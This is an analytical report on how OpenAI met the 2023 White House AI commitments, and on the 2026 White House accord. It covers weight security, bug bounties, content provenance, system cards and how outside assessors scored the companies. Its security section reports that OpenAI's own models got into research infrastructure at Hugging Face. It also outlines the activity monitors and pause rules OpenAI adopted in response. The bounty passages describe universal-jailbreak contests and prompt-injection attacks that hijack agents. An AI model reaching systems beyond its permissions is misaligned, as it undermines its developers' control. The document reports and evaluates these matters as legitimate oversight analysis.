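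OpenAI wrote the 2026 framework to meet binding requirements in California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The voluntary commitment may have led to better security earlier, but the law seems to have done more to make OpenAI describe its security. The document mentions outside audits and penetration tests without giving their results, so readers still have to take most of its claims on trust.

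The Hugging Face incident is the main evidence against OpenAI on this commitment, because OpenAI's own models had got into parts of its research infrastructure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes the response. The company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet-connected tools, then decided case by case which work could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also isolated risky workloads more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing access privileges.

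OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. In the new system, automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to stronger investigators. Staff who can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

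The August post describes no theft of weights, so the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the commitment. But OpenAI had promised an "appropriately secure environment", and the repairs suggest that its research environment was not secure enough for models with these skills. The 2023 commitment was written with spies and disloyal staff in mind, but by 2026 the models themselves were an insider threat. In November OpenAI announced another round of tests of its defences with Cathedral, an outside security company.

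### Bug bounties

OpenAI (2023) launched its bug bounty in April 2023, three months before the commitments, and invited security researchers to report vulnerabilities in its systems. The rules, reproduced in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*, put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had a separate security effect. OpenAI explained that problems with this content are not discrete bugs that someone can fix directly and often need substantial research. It asked people to report them on a separate form, without a reward.

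Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch, objected in 2024 that OpenAI's bounty left out problems with its models even though the commitment covered them. But he told Transformer that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies", because the language was so vague. The commitment's wording supports both points. It gives "unsafe behaviors" as its example of a weakness, and OpenAI excluded those. But it also lets a company include its AI systems in an existing bounty, and OpenAI's covered ChatGPT as a product. The Federation of American Scientists was stricter, writing almost a year on that few signatories had lived up to this commitment.

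OpenAI began to fill the gap in July 2025, two years after the commitments. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 that autumn. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned these contests into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

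In March 2026, OpenAI also opened a public bounty for safety flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the programme covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do harm, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by agents. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope, though OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix.

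The older security bounty is still the larger programme. It had paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported a further rise in its rewards that November. OpenAI now meets the commitment in substance for agents and for the most dangerous biological misuse, but someone who finds another kind of jailbreak usually still can't claim a reward.

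### Marking of AI-made media

In February 2024 OpenAI began attaching provenance data to DALL-E 3 images using C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. It warned at the time that people could easily remove the data, that most social media platforms stripped it from uploads, and that a screenshot would not include it.

That May, OpenAI gave a group of testers a detector for DALL-E 3 images. In OpenAI's own tests, the tool recognised about 98% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It flagged only 5 to 10% of images from other companies' models, but the commitment required only a tool that recognised a company's own content. OpenAI also joined the steering committee of the C2PA standard, in keeping with its promise to work with industry. It added an audio watermark to Voice Engine, its voice-copying system, which it had released only to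 a small group. The commitment exempts the default voices of AI assistants, so ChatGPT's standard voices don't need a watermark.

Marking became more important with Sora 2, the video model that OpenAI released in September 2025 with an app for sharing videos. Each video carried a visible moving watermark and C2PA provenance data, and OpenAI kept internal tools for tracing videos back to Sora. Within days, people were offering tools to remove the visible watermark. That October, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its provenance data intact to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to see the note.

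OpenAI has done most of what the commitment specifies, more thoroughly for images and video than for audio. But the commitment's stated purpose was to let users understand what is AI-made, and the marks often fail to do that once a file leaves OpenAI's products. The platforms are partly to blame, though most of them made no such commitment.

### Public reports

The test for this commitment is whether OpenAI published a system card with each significant new model. Its record for the main releases from May 2024 to August 2025 is as follows.

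| Release | Date | System card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Same day |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Same day |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day |

OpenAI published a system card on release day for five of the eight releases. The twelve-week delay for GPT-4o was the most serious, because millions of people were using the model before they could read about its risks. Deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, was based on a version of o3 that OpenAI had not yet released separately, so for three weeks its paying users had a more capable system than any OpenAI had documented. The commitment sets no deadline, so OpenAI could argue that a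 late report still counts. Only GPT-4.1 never received a card, and OpenAI relied on the scope clause to justify the omission.

Google, another signatory, had a similar lapse. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and announced that the model led a popular ranking of AI systems, so the commitment applied even if its threshold rises as the industry's models improve. Google did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 16 April. It said the first release was experimental, although members of the public could already use it. Google's delay was much shorter than OpenAI's with GPT-4o, but the two cases suggest that both companies prioritized the launch date when the report was not ready.

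OpenAI now has less freedom to do this. It says in its 2026 framework that it documents its risk assessments in formal model reports and publishes details in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. For the most capable models, it decides at least every six months whether a report needs updating. These duties apply to models that meet the legal definitions, so a smaller release could still not be covered.

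### Research and public benefit

Almost any activity satisfies the last two commitments. OpenAI has regularly published safety research, and its *Safety* news page lists new protections for teenagers in October 2026. Its *Security* page lists Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems, which fits the promise to help combat cyber threats. However, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising the team's research 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured at the time of the promise. Disbanding the team fits poorly with a promise to advance safety research, but the commitment names no team, budget or result that OpenAI had to maintain.

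## How outside assessors scored the companies

Two outside assessments cover all eight commitments. Melissa Heikkilä published the first in MIT Technology Review in July 2024, and Wang and colleagues published the second in 2025. OpenAI scored highest among the sixteen companies in the 2025 study. The significance of that ranking depends on what the assessors accepted as evidence and how they counted it.

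### How the assessors worked

Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. Outside researchers commented on the answers, and Heikkilä graded each commitment. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the companies had taken some technical steps, such as red-teaming and watermarking, and had invested in safety research, but there was less evidence of progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reports. Heikkilä graded the protection of model weights "Good". This method lets a company get credit for unpublished work, but the company chooses what to tell the journalist.

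Wang and colleagues relied on documents instead. They tied each of their 30 indicators to a passage quoted from the commitments. The commitment on societal risks, for example, was split into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then searched blog posts, technical reports, usage policies and similar material, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They counted only what a company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1.

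Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. The study describes this as substantial agreement, which is a little generous because each question had only two possible answers. Two people who guessed at random, but answered yes at about the rate found in the final scores, would agree about half the time. The scorers got roughly halfway from that baseline to perfect agreement.

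The whole team settled the other 117 disputed answers by discussion, about seven per company. OpenAI finished one point ahead of Anthropic and two ahead of Google, so the order of the top three could easily have been different. The gap between those three and the bottom of the list is much too large for the disputed answers to explain.

### The results

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. The average was about 53%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had only five months to publish anything before the cut-off. It signed on 26 July 2024, the date of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

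The table shows OpenAI's points for each commitment beside the average for the six companies that answered Heikkilä and the average for all sixteen. The averages for the six are calculated from the study's individual scores.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Six companies that answered | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 67% | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 83% | 53% |
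| 3. Model weights | 2 of 3 | 44% | 23% |
| 4. Reporting of flaws | 2 of 2 | 75% | 34% |
| 5. Marking of content | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| 6. Public reports | 5 of 7 | 81% | 64% |
| 7. Societal risks | 3 of 4 | 75% | 55% |
| 8. Society's challenges | 2 of 3 | 50% | 35% |

OpenAI missed five indicators:

- **Insider threats.** The researchers found no public evidence of a detection programme. OpenAI has since described its measures against insiders, so it might earn this point today.
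- **Limitations.** The o1 system card covered a number of safety challenges but did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively.
- **Appropriate uses.** OpenAI's usage policies listed what people must not do with its models, and the researchers found no matching account of what the models were suitable for.
- **Trust and safety teams.** OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.
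- **Public understanding.** OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education and literacy. The researchers gave no point because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its nature, limits and impact. No company met this indicator.

Two of the five concern the content of public reports. OpenAI scored lower on that commitment than Anthropic, Google, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia.

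The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were a better match for the first group's business practices. They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%. The two findings largely overlap, because all six members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the later group's average, so signing two months earlier explains little. The six high scorers are large developers of general-purpose models, the kind of company the White House wrote the list for.

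Forum membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence on two of the information-sharing indicators. Most of the gap would remain without those two indicators, with members averaging about 73% and the other ten companies about 42%.

### How the scoring choices change the numbers

The study contains two averages for the protection of model weights, 17% and 22.9%. They differ because of Palantir, which mainly sells software platforms. The researchers did not consider it a frontier developer, so they gave it all three points by default. With those points, the sixteen companies have 11 of a possible 48, or 22.9%. Without them, they have 8 of 48, or 17%. Excluding Palantir altogether gives 8 of 45, or 18%.

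The same three points explain why Palantir's total is 36.7% in the body of the study and 47% in its charts. The headline overall average of 53.3% includes those points, but the headline figure for weight security does not.

Companies received more default points on the commitment to mark AI-made media. Anthropic's flagship model produced only text, so the company got all four points for marking audio and images by default. Without those four indicators, its score drops from 24 of 30 (80%) to 20 of 26 (77%). Seven other companies got the same four points for the same reason. If these 32 points are removed from both the points earned and the points available, the sixteen companies together met 224 of the 448 indicators that applied to them, exactly half. The average score on this commitment was 92% across all sixteen companies and about 84% among the eight that did make such media.

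Counting a duty that does not apply to a company as a failure would be unfair, but counting it as a success rewards the company for products it doesn't sell. Leaving the question out would have avoided both problems.

The choice of weights matters less. Public reporting is worth seven of the 30 points and the reporting of flaws only two, so a company gains more by documenting its models well than by paying well for bug reports. If every commitment counts equally, OpenAI stays first and rises to 85%, Anthropic falls to 77% and the average drops to 49%.

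One of OpenAI's points is doubtful. Wang and colleagues credit the company with expanding its bug bounty to cover problems with its models, although the programme's rules excluded most such problems. Without that point, OpenAI would score 24 out of 30, the same as Anthropic.

### Where the two assessments differ

The magazine rated the protection of model weights "Good", but the commitment was among the lowest-scoring in the study. This is partly because the two assessments covered different companies. The six that answered Heikkilä averaged 44% on this commitment in the study and earned every point awarded for it, apart from Palantir's default credits. The other ten, most of which have less to protect, lowered the average.

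The rest comes mainly from the kind of evidence used. Meta had announced plans to set up insider-threat detection, but Wang and colleagues wanted proof that it had done so and gave it zero for the whole commitment. They also required measures specific to model weights, so Cohere got no credit for restricting access to its cloud infrastructure in general. A reporter who asks a company about its security will also hear about plans and general measures. Neither the scores nor the company's answers show whether the weights are safe. The researchers acknowledge that describing security measures in full could weaken them, but each of the three indicators had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably have published more.

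On other commitments, the study was more generous than Heikkilä, who found less progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws and public reports. The same six companies score 83%, 75% and 81% on these in the study. Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The scoring rules explain some of the discrepancy. Under information sharing, each of the six earned three of the four points by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum or to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Membership is easier to prove than useful exchanges of information, which mostly take place in private.

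### What a point means

Wang and colleagues count a company's silence as failure, arguing that the promises were public and prominent and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document.

A single document or event could be enough to earn a company a point. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the same public challenge. Salesforce reported nineteen internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but got no points for red-teaming, because it had not described them in enough detail.

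For some indicators, the researchers asked for more than the companies had promised. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety results but lost the point on reporting safety evaluations because their results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Yet the commitment lets companies withhold some results on these risks.

The researchers did not deduct points for conduct that ran against a commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though, as the researchers note, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The same rule helped OpenAI, which lost no points for publishing the GPT-4o system card twelve weeks late, since the researchers judged o1 and did not score timing. OpenAI also earned the point for safety research in the year it disbanded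 its Superalignment team.

Neither assessment shows that the commitments caused the practices it scored. Rishi Bommasani, one of the four researchers behind the study, had raised this problem in 2024. OpenAI's bug bounty predates the commitments, so the two points it earned for flaw reporting don't measure the commitments' effect. All sixteen companies report what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, because developers want customers to know.

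Measuring the commitments' effect would require scoring the same companies on the same indicators as of July 2023 and comparing them with similar developers that had not signed. Even then, it would be hard to separate that effect from other causes, such as the 2023 executive order and preparation for European law. The scores are evidence about disclosure and, less directly, about conduct.

### The recommendations and the 2026 accord

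Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. Each commitment should specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. Duties should be assigned to particular companies or roles in the supply chain, so that a company that trains no models is not asked to guard model weights. The public should also be able to verify the results. For instance, each company could report six months after signing what it did for each commitment and what it would have done anyway. White House commitments from 2024 on sexual abuse imagery already met some of these recommendations, with different duties for Meta and Microsoft because they run different services.

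The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a test of whether later promises were better designed. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which had joined the first group in 2023, did not sign.

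*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, an Axios report (Basu, 2026), describes the document as one page long and "deliberately light-touch". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its four parts. A company sets up internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether the models meet safety requirements and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team runs the controls. An external auditor verifies that they work, and an independent committee of the board reviews the auditor's reports and oversees any repairs.

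The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

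This is more precise than the 2023 commitments, which had no deadlines. A company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by a certain day. The later steps are looser. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. The minimum standards are internal. Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every December deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

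The choice of auditor is another weak point. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion article, Desai (2026) alleges a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still fair, because a loosely defined audit would let the companies set their own standard, as they did for red-teaming in 2023.

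The accord is better targeted than the 2023 list. All six signatories develop their own AI models, and the duties concern the control of those models, so a signatory could satisfy little of the accord by default. It also addresses a danger that the 2023 text left out. The White House wants controls that keep models from getting into technical systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face that summer. But all six companies accepted the same duties, whether they mainly sell chips, run social networks or build chatbots, and Microsoft and Amazon, which both scored above average in the study, did not sign.

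The accord does worst on public verification. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the reported terms requires the company to publish those reports, so outsiders may not learn what the auditor found. In this respect the accord asks for less than the 2023 commitments, which included a public report on each significant new model.

It will also be hard to tell what the accord changes, because Deutscher reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. A dedicated team also doesn't guarantee much unless managers listen to it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face incident (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord calls for giving oversight staff enough power to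 do their work. OpenAI and the other first signatories made a similar promise about their trust and safety teams in 2023, but in the study only Google and Inflection earned the point for it.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that the administration had announced no way to enforce it. Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would pursue bad actors, but he did not mention the FTC, which could act on a broken promise. According to Basu, the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, but Trump, unlike Biden in 2023, opposes federal legislation.
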